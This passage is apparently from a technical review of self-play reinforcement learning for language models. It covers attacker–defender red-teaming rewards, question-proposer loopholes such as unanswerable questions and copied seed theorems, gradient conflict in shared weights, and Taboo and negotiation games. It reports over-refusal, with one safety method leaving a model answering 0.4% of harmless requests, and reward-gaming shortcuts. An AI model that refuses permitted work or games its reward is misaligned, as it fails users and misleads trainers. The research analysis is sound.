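Self-RedTeam instead includes a score for appropriate refusals in the zero-sum part of the reward. If the defender gains a point for avoiding harm and another for deciding correctly whether to refuse, and loses a point for each failure, it gets 2 for refusing a harmful request, 2 for helpfully answering a harmless one, and 0 for refusing a harmless one. On an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that refuses everything averages 1, while one that refuses only the harmful requests averages 2. The attacker also has a reason to send harmless requests to a defender that refuses too much. Half of the original requests are harmless,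 and the faithfulness bonus encourages the attacker to keep those harmless. This bonus is one of the terms that stop the two roles' rewards from cancelling, and it helps to keep the defender useful.

Excessive refusal happens in practice. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also tested a different adversarial training method, LLM-LAT, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It almost eliminated harmful responses, but the model then answered only 0.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 92.4%.

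### Questions that nobody can answer

Opposed rewards can also damage the task. If a proposer writes questions and earns a point whenever the solver fails, a question with no correct answer always earns the point. Ruling out joint gains doesn't prevent this, because the proposer can do it without the solver's cooperation. The unfiltered runs of Pu and colleagues had the same weakness.

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) met the problem in *Search Self-play* while training a model to answer questions with a search engine. The proposer receives a known answer from a public dataset, searches for related facts, and writes a question that should lead to that answer. The solver, which shares the proposer's weights, then searches for the answer. The proposer's reward and the solver's average reward always add up to 1, so if the solver succeeds in one of four attempts, the proposer earns 0.75.

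To keep the questions fair, Lu and colleagues added a cooperative condition. They collect the documents that the proposer found and have the solver answer the question from those documents alone, without searching. Only questions that it answers correctly enter the contest. The proposer therefore has to write a question that the solver can answer with the evidence in hand but struggles to answer when it has to find the evidence itself. In their notation, the proposer $u$ and the solver $v$ play

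$$\min_u \max_v \; \mathbb{E}[\text{correct by searching}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{correct from the documents}] = 1.$$

Rewarding both parts at once made training inefficient, because a wrong question spoils the competitive reward no matter how well it does on the rest. Filtering out such questions worked better. Simple rules also remove questions that are very short, contain the answer, or come from a proposer that never searched.

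The condition created another loophole. Suppose the proposer is given five biographies and asks, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The solver can answer with the five biographies but not without them. Lu and colleagues countered this by mixing in documents retrieved for other questions. The proposer can't predict which ones will appear, so its question has to identify the answer even among people who aren't in its own documents.

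The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of general questions and four sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. The starting figures are averages of its scores on the individual sets.

| Training | General questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Contest without the document check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
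| Check with no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check with 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check, opposed training barely improved on the starting model. Adding the check raised scores on general questions by nine points, far more than chance would explain in tests with 500 questions per set. The best number of unrelated documents is less certain, because many of those rows differ by only a point or two. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop at seven documents to the solver becoming confused during the check, which would make it reject good questions as well as bad ones.

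Competition still helped once the questions were fair. Training only the solver against a fixed proposer raised the average over all seven test sets from 41.5 to 44.2, while training both roles raised it to 49.5. Against the fixed proposer, the solver soon won about 90% of the time and then began to get worse on two of the test sets. When both roles trained, the solver's success rate in the contest rose and later dipped slightly, which is consistent with the proposer learning to write harder questions.

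### Paying for progress instead of failure

A fair, difficult question can still teach the solver little. The solver may fail equally often on a tedious calculation and on a problem that requires a new idea, and a reward based on failure scores both the same. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces that reward with an estimate of how much a task would improve the solver.

SOAR, an earlier method, measures the solver's improvement directly. It trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed problems and rewards the proposer for the copy's gain in accuracy on reference problems. This takes a lot of compute. The reimplementation in *CompassPlay* needed 16 short training runs for every step of the main run. It also gave every problem in a group the same reward, however useful each one was.

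*CompassPlay* estimates the gain from gradients instead. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$ be the solver's loss on a set of reference solutions, which is low when the solver finds those solutions probable. Let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the gradient of that loss, and let $g$ be the corresponding gradient for a verified solution to the proposed task. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the proposed task then lowers the reference loss by about

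$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \;\approx\; \eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle.$$

The inner product on the right is large when the two gradients point the same way, but it can also be large because $g$ is long. The proposer's reward is therefore the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which does not depend on their lengths. If $g = (3, 4)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (1, 0)$, the inner product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. Doubling $g$ doubles the inner product and leaves the cosine at 0.6.

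The proposer can earn this reward only on tasks that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all, which excludes impossible tasks and trivial ones. Within that range, the proposer's reward no longer rises as the solver fails more often. Both roles now benefit when the solver improves, so the reward is partly cooperative.

The coding experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model for both roles and checked solutions by running programs. The comparison method, AZR, set the proposer's reward to the solver's failure rate on the same range of partly solved tasks. Over three runs of each, the progress reward beat AZR by 1.50 percentage points on coding and 2.65 on mathematics. The coding gain is more reliable, because the mathematics scores varied by nearly 3 points between runs. The progress reward also used 32 mathematics problems with human-written solutions, which supplied outside information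 about what the solver should learn.

Computing the gradients also added time, so 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours instead of 71. After 60 GPU-hours, the two methods were nearly equal, at 57.2% and 57.4% on coding and 47.1% and 46.9% on mathematics. By 69 hours, the progress reward was slightly ahead.

A second experiment, on proving theorems in the formal language Lean, shows what can go wrong when the roles share an interest. Here the two roles were separate models, and the reference was the solver's proof of a *seed* theorem that the proposer saw in its prompt. A near copy of the seed has almost the same proof and therefore almost the same gradient, so copying earned the proposer a high alignment score. It also earned the solver rewards for proving what it had essentially proved before. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near copies, many of them the seed with its variables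 renamed. Under the failure reward, the share had fallen below 1% by iteration 40.

Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the proposal differed from its seed kept the copying rate below 0.5% from iteration 60 on. With this correction, the solver needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to prove as many target theorems as it had after 150 iterations under the failure reward. After 150 iterations of each, the solver had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 theorems with the progress reward and 2,010 with the failure reward, in one run apiece. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding failure, so the gain depended on the alignment score and not just on discouraging copies.

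## What opposed gradients do to shared weights

The safety guarantee of a zero-sum reward holds only at a Nash equilibrium. When two roles share weights, their updates can cancel each other and stop training before it reaches an equilibrium, while either role could still do better by changing alone.

### Where the two updates cancel

Let one number, $x$, describe how the attacker behaves, and another, $y$, how the defender behaves. The attacker earns $J(x, y)$ and the defender earns $-J(x, y)$. Each role follows the gradient of its own reward, so the attacker moves $x$ along $\partial J/\partial x$ and the defender moves $y$ along $-\partial J/\partial y$. If the roles share weights, $x$ and $y$ are the same number $\theta$, which receives both updates at once:

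$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x}(\theta,\theta) \;-\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial y}(\theta,\theta).$$

Training stops wherever the two derivatives are equal, but a Nash equilibrium inside the allowed range requires both to be zero.

The game $J = xy$, with $x$ and $y$ each between −1 and 1, is the worst case. The attacker's update is $y$ and the defender's is $-x$, so a shared weight $\theta$ that sets both $x$ and $y$ receives $\theta - \theta = 0$ at every value. A model that starts at $\theta = 0.5$ stays there, with the attacker earning 0.25 per round. If the attacker alone moved to $x = 1$, it would earn 0.5, a gain of 0.25. If the defender alone moved to $y = -1$, its reward would rise from −0.25 to 0.5, a gain of 0.75. The exploitability at $\theta = 0.5$ is the sum of these gains, 1. In general it is $2|\theta|$, so only $\theta = 0$ is an equilibrium. The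 gradient is zero and the score is steady at every $\theta$, so a training log would look the same whether or not the model was at the equilibrium.

With separate numbers, the attacker would raise $x$ and the defender would lower $y$, so the pair would not get stuck at (0.5, 0.5). It would circle the equilibrium at (0, 0) without settling there, and because each training step has a finite size, the circle would widen until it reached the limits of the range.

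Separate weights therefore remove one obstacle to reaching an equilibrium, but others remain. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that when each player has its own policy, and the parameters are the probabilities of its actions, the resting points of gradient training are exactly the Nash equilibria, though training may never reach one. This equivalence doesn't hold for neural networks. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) and *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (2019) show that two separate players can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium.

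For example, let $J = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + 2xy + y^2$ and start near $x = y = 0$. With $y$ held at 0, $x = 0$ is the attacker's worst nearby choice, because it would gain by moving $x$ in either direction. But if $x$ rises slightly, the defender responds by lowering $y$, and once $y$ is low enough, the attacker's own gradient pushes $x$ back down. The two players return to (0, 0).

### When both roles benefit from the same change

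Whether shared updates cancel depends on the game. If $J = x - y$, the attacker gains by raising $x$ and the defender by raising $y$. Both updates push $\theta$ upward, so sharing the weight makes it move twice as fast.

One skill can serve both roles. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) trained one network as attacker and defender in a game where the attacker divides the pieces into two sets and the defender destroys one. Good play in either role depends on judging which set is more dangerous. The network learned this judgement and used it in both roles.

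The general rule is that the shared update responds only to what changes when the two roles swap behavior:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}(\theta,\theta) - \frac{\partial J}{\partial y}(\theta,\theta) \;=\; \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[J(x, y) - J(y, x)\big]_{x=y=\theta}.$$

Swapping $x$ and $y$ leaves $xy$ unchanged, so the bracket is zero and the update vanishes. Swapping them in $x - y$ reverses the sign, so the bracket is $2(x - y)$ and no part of either role's update cancels.

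A programming choice can eliminate the update even in a favorable game. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves that in a symmetric zero-sum game, differentiating one player's reward through both copies of the model gives exactly zero, because a model playing itself averages a reward of zero whatever its weights are. For example, if $J = x - y$, then $J(\theta, \theta)$ is always 0 and so is its gradient, although each role's own gradient is 1. A training program avoids this by applying each role's reward only to the text that role wrote, which amounts to holding the opponent fixed while computing the gradient.

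### The game that shared weights play

*Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) examines what kind of equilibrium a shared policy can reach. Its intended application is market simulation, where one network plays many types of trader, but the result applies to any pair of roles.

They show that the shared update is the same, on average, as a simple procedure: give every role the current policy, pick one role at random, and improve its reward while the others keep the old policy. This is ordinary self-play in a different game. Each of two players submits one policy, and a coin toss decides which of them attacks. They compare it to submitting a chess program without knowing whether it will play white or black. With two opposed roles, a player that submits $\pi_1$ against $\pi_2$ earns on average

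$$\hat V(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_1, \pi_2) - J(\pi_2, \pi_1)\big].$$

A *shared equilibrium* is a policy such that, if both players submit it, neither gains by submitting a different one.

If a policy can change its behavior in each role independently, a shared equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Changing only one role's behavior to improve its payoff would also raise the average payoff, so neither role can gain by changing alone at a shared equilibrium. This no longer follows if one number, $\theta$, controls both roles. In the game $J = xy$, moving from 0.5 to 1 against an opponent that stays at 0.5 gains 0.25 as attacker and loses 0.25 as defender. The average payoff is zero for every pair of values, so every $\theta$ is a shared equilibrium, including the highly exploitable ones.

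Vadori and colleagues also prove that self-play reaches an approximate shared equilibrium in a finite number of steps if each step improves the payoff by some minimum amount and the game has a certain measure of skill. The measure must be bounded and must rise whenever a policy finds a change that beats its current version. Matching pennies has no such measure, because a series of improvements can return the policy to where it started. If both roles show heads, the column role gains by switching to tails. The row role then gains by switching to tails, the column role by returning to heads, and the row role by returning to heads. Safety training could loop in a similar way if the defender forgot old attacks while learning to resist new ones.

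### How role prompts loosen the tie

A model with a single parameter is the extreme case of shared weights, because changing one role changes the other equally. In a language model, the two role prompts produce different activations. The gradient for a weight depends on the activations that reach it, so the two roles' updates fall partly on different weights.

In a slightly larger toy model, the attacker's behavior is $x = s + a$ and the defender's is $y = s + d$, where $s$ is shared and $a$ and $d$ each belong to one role. The game is $J = xy$, starting from $s = 0.5$ and $a = d = 0$. The updates to $s$ still cancel, but the model is no longer stuck, because a step of size 0.1 raises $a$ to 0.05 and lowers $d$ to −0.05. This moves the attacker to 0.55 and the defender to 0.45.

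The only remaining resting point is the true equilibrium at $x = y = 0$, however small the updates to $a$ and $d$ are. Smaller updates only make the roles separate more slowly. The pair then circles the equilibrium without settling on it, as two fully separate numbers would.

Two gradients cancel completely only if they have equal length and point in exactly opposite directions. This is easy to arrange with a single weight, but very unlikely in real networks, which have billions, unless the training method forces it.

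### When one answer plays both roles

Nie and colleagues' model reads a payoff matrix and proposes strategies for both the row and column players in a single response. A designer who wanted self-play might score that response twice, giving it $r$ as the row player and $-r$ as the column player. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, so if both scores enter the same group, they cancel and the update is exactly zero.

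If three responses earn 5, 1 and −1 as the row player, the group contains these three rewards and their negatives. The six rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.

| Response | Row reward | Row advantage | Column reward | Column advantage | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.67 | −5 | −1.67 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 | −1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

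Both roles' advantages multiply the same gradient because they apply to the same text. The row role's update makes response A more likely, and the column role's update makes it less likely by the same amount. The two updates cancel in every batch, whereas an ordinary noisy update is zero only on average. A KL penalty can still move the weights, but only toward the reference model, so such movement does not show that the model is learning the game.

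Giving each role its own group would not prevent the cancellation here, because the same text is still rewarded with both $r$ and $-r$. The three row rewards average 1.67, so response A's advantage before division is 3.33 as the row player and −3.33 as the column player. The two groups have equal standard deviations, so the advantages still cancel after division.

Nie and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply when each role has its own copy of the policy and each copy receives only that role's update. It also doesn't apply when the two roles' normalization groups are asymmetric, for example because they contain different responses. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 in the row group and 6 in the column group, and both averages are 0. Response A's advantages are then 1.67 for the row player and −0.83 for the column player, which sum to 0.83. The update is nonzero only because the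 row player's reward now counts twice as much as the column player's.

In most attacker–defender training, the two roles' gradients need not cancel. In SPIRAL and Self-RedTeam, for example, each role writes its own text in response to its own prompt, so the two terms in the update have different gradients.

Nie and colleagues chose a cooperative reward for their own training. The reward for each response is 1 minus the exploitability of the strategy pair it proposes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the row and column strategies improve together. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 2×2 and 3×3 games and gave it four tries at each unseen 5×5 game. The share of games in which at least one try came close to an equilibrium rose from 2% to an average of 37% across three training runs, which reached 58%, 40% and 14%. Training on solved examples instead reached 61%.

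### A baseline for each role

Even when the two roles write different texts, opposed rewards make the updates noisy. Liu and colleagues address this in SPIRAL with *role-conditioned advantage estimation*. For each game $G$ and role $p$, the program keeps a running average of the rewards, $b_{G,p}$, and uses it as the baseline:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1 - \alpha) R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}.$$

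The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. If the old baseline is 0.4, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the player wins 1 point, the new baseline is 0.46 and the advantage is 0.54. The program updates the baseline before it computes the advantage, so the current reward affects its own baseline. This is harmless because it only multiplies every advantage by $\alpha$, here turning 0.6 into 0.54.

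A single baseline for both roles is useless in a zero-sum game, because the average reward across the two roles is always zero. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest. The first player's average reward is then 0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. With a baseline of zero, training makes most of the first player's responses more likely and most of the second player's less likely, even when neither played unusually well or badly. These effects average out over many games, but they add noise to each batch.

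If we ignore the small effect of $\alpha$, role baselines give the first player an advantage of 0.6 for a win and −1.4 for a loss, and the second player 1.4 for a win and −0.6 for a loss. The average squared advantage falls from 1 to 0.84. If the first player won 90% of the time, it would fall to 0.36, so role baselines matter most in lopsided games.

Liu and colleagues compared training with and without role baselines on the games SPIRAL uses. Without them, the model's reasoning before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, leaving bare answers such as "bet", and its average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With them, its responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and its benchmark score rose from 40% to 47%. They say in one place that the collapse in reasoning happened within 100 training steps, and in another that it happened after 200.

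The paper attributes the collapse to gradient noise. That fits the mathematics, since a baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. But the experiment doesn't show that sharing weights caused the collapse, because it didn't test two separate networks without baselines, which might have collapsed too.

For the same reason, role baselines cannot remove a false resting point. In the game $J = xy$, they would make each role's gradient estimate more accurate, but the two gradients would still cancel.

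Self-RedTeam goes a step further. Liu and colleagues normalize the advantages separately for the attacker and the defender, subtracting the role's average and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A^{\text{norm}}_{P} = \frac{A_P - \text{mean}(A_P)}{\text{std}(A_P) + \epsilon},$$

where $P$ is the role and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. They report that this was critical for letting one model learn from opposite rewards.

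Dividing by each role's standard deviation, unlike the subtraction, can change the direction of the average update. If the rewards were exactly zero-sum, the two standard deviations would be equal and the division would not change the balance between the roles. But Self-RedTeam's attacker also earns the faithfulness bonus, so its rewards may vary more. If the attacker's standard deviation were 2 and the defender's 1, a one-point difference in reward would count half as much for the attacker as for the defender.

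In the game $J = xy$, this imbalance would change the update from 0 to $\theta/2 - \theta = -\theta/2$, so $\theta$ would no longer be stuck and would move toward the equilibrium at zero. If the defender's rewards were more variable instead, the update would be $\theta/2$. Rescaling would then push $\theta$ away from zero until it reached 1 or −1, which is a worse point because the defender could gain 2 points there by changing alone.

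### How much the gradients conflict in a language model

La Malfa and colleagues measured the conflict directly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The untrained model played both roles in 500 conversations, half based on harmful goals and half on harmless prompts. For each conversation, they computed the gradient each role's reward would produce on the shared weights, without updating them, and took the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of −1 means the gradients point in opposite directions, as in the game $J = xy$, and 0 means they are unrelated.

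They repeated the measurement in two ways with a trained attacker adapter and a trained defender adapter. In one, they took the gradients with respect to the shared weights, as if those weights were being trained. In the other, they compared the gradients of the adapters' own parameters.

| Who plays | Where the gradients are measured | Mean cosine | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Shared weights | −0.00831 | 66% |
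| Trained adapters | Shared weights | −0.00622 | 65% |
| Trained adapters | Each adapter's own parameters | −0.00008 | 53% |

The gradients on the shared weights oppose each other systematically but very weakly. Unrelated gradients would have a negative cosine about half the time, but the 95% confidence interval for the untrained model's mean cosine runs from −0.0100 to −0.0066, entirely below zero. If two gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.0083, adding them loses only about 0.8% of the sum of their squared lengths, compared with all of it in the one-number game.

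Attacker and defender gradients could conflict strongly over a batch even if their cosine is weak in single conversations. Each gradient is mostly noise, but if all the attacker gradients shared a small component that opposed one shared by all the defender gradients, the opposition would build up as training summed gradients across conversations. As a control, La Malfa and colleagues paired the attacker's gradient from one harmful conversation with the defender's gradient from another. The mean cosine was +0.00095, compared with −0.00998 for gradients from the same conversation. The opposition is therefore specific to each conversation, and there is little sign that it would accumulate over a batch of different prompts.

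Another control removed the rewards and compared the gradients for making each role's own text more likely. Their cosine was +0.059, which is unsurprising because the attacker and defender are writing about the same subject. When each role was rewarded only for the final verdict on a harmful conversation, the cosine was −0.057, almost equal and opposite. Much of the measured conflict may therefore arise because the two texts have slightly similar gradients, and opposed rewards make one text more likely and the other less likely.

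The final-verdict figure is about six times as large as the −0.00998 from the actual training method, which also scores each turn of the conversation. A cosine like this therefore means little unless we know how the advantages were computed.

The conflict on harmless prompts (−0.00663) deserves particular caution. La Malfa and colleagues attribute it to the rewards, because the attacker always loses a point while the defender gains one for a helpful answer. But a constant penalty doesn't distinguish better attacks from worse ones. A baseline computed separately for harmless prompts would remove the penalty, and perhaps much of the conflict too.

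The design already guarantees that an update to one adapter cannot overwrite the other, so the near-zero result for the adapters' own parameters adds little. La Malfa and colleagues also prove that a small enough gradient step by the defender improves its reward if the attacker stays fixed. When both adapters change at once, the attacker's new behavior can cancel that improvement, just as separate players in the game $J = xy$ keep undoing each other's gains.

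These figures come from one model and, for the adapters, one trained checkpoint. Because nobody applied the gradients to the shared weights, the measurements don't show whether the conflict would grow as both roles improved, or whether a cosine of −0.008 would make the finished model worse.

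## Word and board games played by one model against itself

We cannot infer what kind of model the training produces from a weak conflict between the two roles' gradients. Games are a good place to find out because their rules determine the winner, so there is no judge that could become lenient.

### Adversarial Taboo

*Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) introduced a word game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker receives a secret word and tries to make the defender say it in ordinary conversation. The defender tries to work out the word before saying it by accident, and has only one guess.

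Suppose the word is "ladder". The attacker asks how the defender would get a cat down from a roof. If the defender answers "I'd fetch a ladder", the attacker wins. A more careful defender says it would call the fire brigade, so the attacker asks what the firefighters would lean against the wall. That question is too obvious, so the defender announces that the word is "ladder" and wins.

Yao and colleagues tested the game with separate question-asking and question-answering systems, whose strategies they designed by hand. When the defender answered every question, the attacker won 99.5% of games. Letting the defender guess when it was confident cut this to 39.7%. The attacker's win rate then rose to 70.8% when it asked about related concepts instead of the word itself, and fell to 55.7% when the defender sometimes held back its most confident answer. Self-play is meant to let a model discover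 such strategies without anyone designing them.

### One model on both sides of Taboo

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, trained one model to play both roles in an adversarial language game, a method they call SPAG. They applied it separately to LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, both modest models by 2024 standards. Neither model followed the rules reliably at first, so the researchers began by training each to imitate the winner's moves in games that GPT-4 had played against itself.

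Self-play then ran in three rounds. In each round, a frozen copy of the model played both sides, using a list of 50,000 common words, and the model learned from the recorded games. This is *offline* learning because the games come from the frozen copy, not from the model as it changes. The winner of each game earned 1 point in total and the loser −1, while a tie gave both players 0. Later turns received a larger share of the points because they had more influence on the result.

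Cheng and colleagues used zero-sum rewards but trained each role only on the games it had won, because they found that negative advantages made training unstable and damaged the model's general language ability. When the attacker wins, its lines become more likely, and the defender's lines receive no update. An ordinary self-play update would also make the defender's lines less likely.

This also means that a role receives no penalty for helping its opponent. In one published game, played by the model before self-play, the attacker's word is "panda", and it keeps giving clues about a black-and-white animal from China until the defender guesses correctly. After one round of self-play, another attacker describes arbitration and asks the defender to name it. The reward gives an attacker no reason to do this, but training only on wins doesn't directly discourage it either.

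A program decides the winner by searching for the secret word, its plural and its verb endings, so it can miss related words. In one game with the secret word "vaccine", the defender said "vaccination", played on and won. Nothing suggests that the model learned to exploit this gap.

On eight benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, LLaMA's average score rose from 49.17 to 50.22 after imitation and to 52.58 after three rounds of self-play. Baichuan's rose from 54.21 to 55.45 and then to 56.75. (These are geometric means, which penalize a very low score on any one test.)

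Some of the self-play gain came from ordinary instruction data, which Cheng and colleagues mixed into the training to preserve general ability. When they trained the imitation model on that data without self-play, LLaMA reached 51.20 and Baichuan 55.80. The first round of self-play reached 51.69 and 56.09, so the games added perhaps 0.5 points for LLaMA and 0.3 for Baichuan.

### Taboo against guessing games without an opponent

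Cheng and colleagues also trained LLaMA on two guessing games in which the players do not compete. In 20 Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other identifies it through yes-or-no questions. Guess-My-City uses cities instead of objects and also allows open questions. For each game, the model imitated GPT-4's play and then went through one round of self-play with the same training objective.

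| Game | After imitation | After one round of self-play | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Taboo | 50.22 | 51.69 | +1.47 |
| 20 Questions | 46.43 | 47.79 | +1.36 |
| Guess-My-City | 49.46 | 48.78 | −0.68 |

Taboo produced the best final score, and Cheng and colleagues credit its adversarial design, but the results in the last column give little support for that explanation. Self-play improved the model by only 0.11 points more in Taboo than in 20 Questions, which is too small a difference to attribute to the rewards. Most of the gap between the two games' final scores was already there after imitation. Imitating 20 Questions lowered LLaMA's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 45.80 to 36.93, while imitating Taboo left it about the same.

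Guess-My-City did worse, but it differs from Taboo in its range of topics as well as its lack of competition. Cheng and colleagues suggest that its topics are too narrow to improve a model in general. Every game of Guess-My-City is about a city, whereas Taboo conversations can be about anything in a vocabulary of 50,000 words. A wide range of topics might help even if both players wanted the defender to find the word.

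A cleaner experiment would keep the words and conversations the same and change only the rewards, as Liao and colleagues did with negotiation. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) instead train on two different games in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In the cooperative game, a speaker names one feature of a hidden object at a time, and both players earn more if the listener identifies the object quickly. The competitive game is Taboo. The two games require different skills, so a difference between their results could come from the skills or from the rewards.

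### SPIRAL's three games

SPIRAL replaced recorded games with continuous self-play, in which the current model plays both sides and learns from the results at every step. Liu and colleagues used tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with a three-card deck) and a negotiation game in which the players trade resources. Each role had its own baseline.

They compared self-play with training the model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores on eight math and general reasoning benchmarks, none of which include these games.

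| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had no instruction tuning, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models already trained to follow instructions or to reason gained 2.0 and 1.4. Self-play may therefore have brought out abilities that ordinary training also brings out, such as working through a problem before answering.

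The results on the games support the same conclusion. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the base Qwen3-4B model won 18.7% of games on average across six games. The self-play model, which had trained on only three of the six, won 59.5%, but the standard instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without this training. In a dice game called Pig, the base model won 0.2% of the time, while a version trained only on tic-tac-toe won 97.6%. Tic-tac-toe teaches no dice strategy, so much of that improvement probably came from learning to read rules and give usable moves.

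Liu and colleagues think some of the gain came from specific habits of reasoning, such as calculating expected value. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player holding the lowest card and facing a bet loses 1 chip by folding and 2 by calling, so a player who compares the two should fold. They used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but 28% of the solutions, while division into cases appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. The habits became more common as mathematics scores rose, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove that the games taught the habits.

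Liu and colleagues also replaced the copy of the model with fixed opponents. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Against fixed opponents from the Mistral and Gemini families, the model learned somewhat at first but then stopped improving, and its reasoning gains were smaller than with self-play. Its win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. Liu and colleagues interpret this rise as the model exploiting a static opponent, although a model that was getting better at the games would also win more. The smaller reasoning gains are better evidence for their view.

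This comparison supports using an opponent that improves along with the model. It doesn't test the effect of opposed rewards, because the game was also zero-sum against the fixed opponents.

### When every game ends the same way

An improving opponent does not help training if the result of the game becomes predictable. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by self-play on a negotiation game with free conversation. Its rewards and game lengths changed as expected of a model learning the rules, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini-2.0 model declined.

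They measured the variety of results with what they call match entropy. If $p_o$ is the share of games that end in outcome $o$ (win, draw or loss), then

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_o p_o \log p_o.$$

This measure is 1 when the three outcomes are equally common and 0 when every game ends the same way. In ordinary self-play, it fell close to 0 after a short period of exploration.

Learning stops when every game ends the same way. If player A always wins, A's baseline approaches 1 and B's approaches −1. Each player's reward then equals its baseline, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if every game is a draw. The model can remain stuck even if neither player benefits and a better strategy exists, because it no longer samples any play from which it could learn to play differently.

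Their remedy, called DEPT, keeps two running averages of each role's reward, one fast and one slow. When the averages agree and match entropy is low, the method treats training as stuck. It measures this with a weight

$$w = \big(1 - \tanh|b_{\text{fast}} - b_{\text{slow}}|\big)\sqrt{1 - H}.$$

As $w$ approaches 1, a baseline that depends on the result replaces the ordinary one. The new baseline is the highest value the role's fast average has ever reached if the result is the most common one, and the lowest value otherwise.

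Suppose A wins 95% of games and B wins the rest, so the ordinary baselines are 0.9 for A and −0.9 for B. Suppose also that during training, A's fast average has ranged from −0.2 to 0.9, and B's from −0.9 to 0.2. At full strength, the remedy changes the advantages as follows.

| | A wins, as usual | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| **A, ordinary baseline** | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| **B, ordinary baseline** | −0.1 | 1.9 |
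| **A, with the remedy** | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| **B, with the remedy** | −1.2 | 1.9 |

Training now pushes B strongly away from its usual losing play. A still earns more reward for winning than for losing, but the difference has shrunk from 2 points to 0.9, while B's has grown to 3.1.

The remedy also changes the game, because a baseline that depends on the result does more than correct for noise. The two advantages now add up to −1.1 when A wins and 1.1 when B wins. The roles still compete, but their combined advantage is higher when the result is unusual. In effect, the method restores learning by making the reward partly competitive and partly cooperative.

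Wang and colleagues tested the finished models against GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models. The table shows the average win rate of Qwen3-4B-Base, with draws not counted as wins. In Don't Say It, each player has a secret word and tries to get the other player to say it. In Two Dollar, the players bargain over a fixed sum.

| Training | Don't Say It | Negotiation | Two Dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
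| SPIRAL | 45.9% | 16.8% | 27.7% |
| DEPT | 56.7% | 32.4% | 34.1% |

DEPT's lead over SPIRAL in negotiation shrank on a harder version of the game with randomized values. For the smaller model, the lead fell from 15.5 points to 2.8, with DEPT winning 15.4% of games and SPIRAL 12.6%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 14.6 points to 10.6. More varied results during training do not guarantee that the smaller model learned a more general way to negotiate.

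Reasoning gains also depended on the games. In these experiments, SPIRAL raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 31.1 to 34.7, while DEPT reached 38.7. SPIRAL's gain of 3.6 points was much smaller than the 10.5 points that Liu and colleagues found with their own games and test settings.

### Many games instead of three

Changing the game repeatedly can also discourage narrow habits. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 26 new two-player games. They added the three games from SPIRAL, then varied the rules, board sizes and notation to produce 336 versions.

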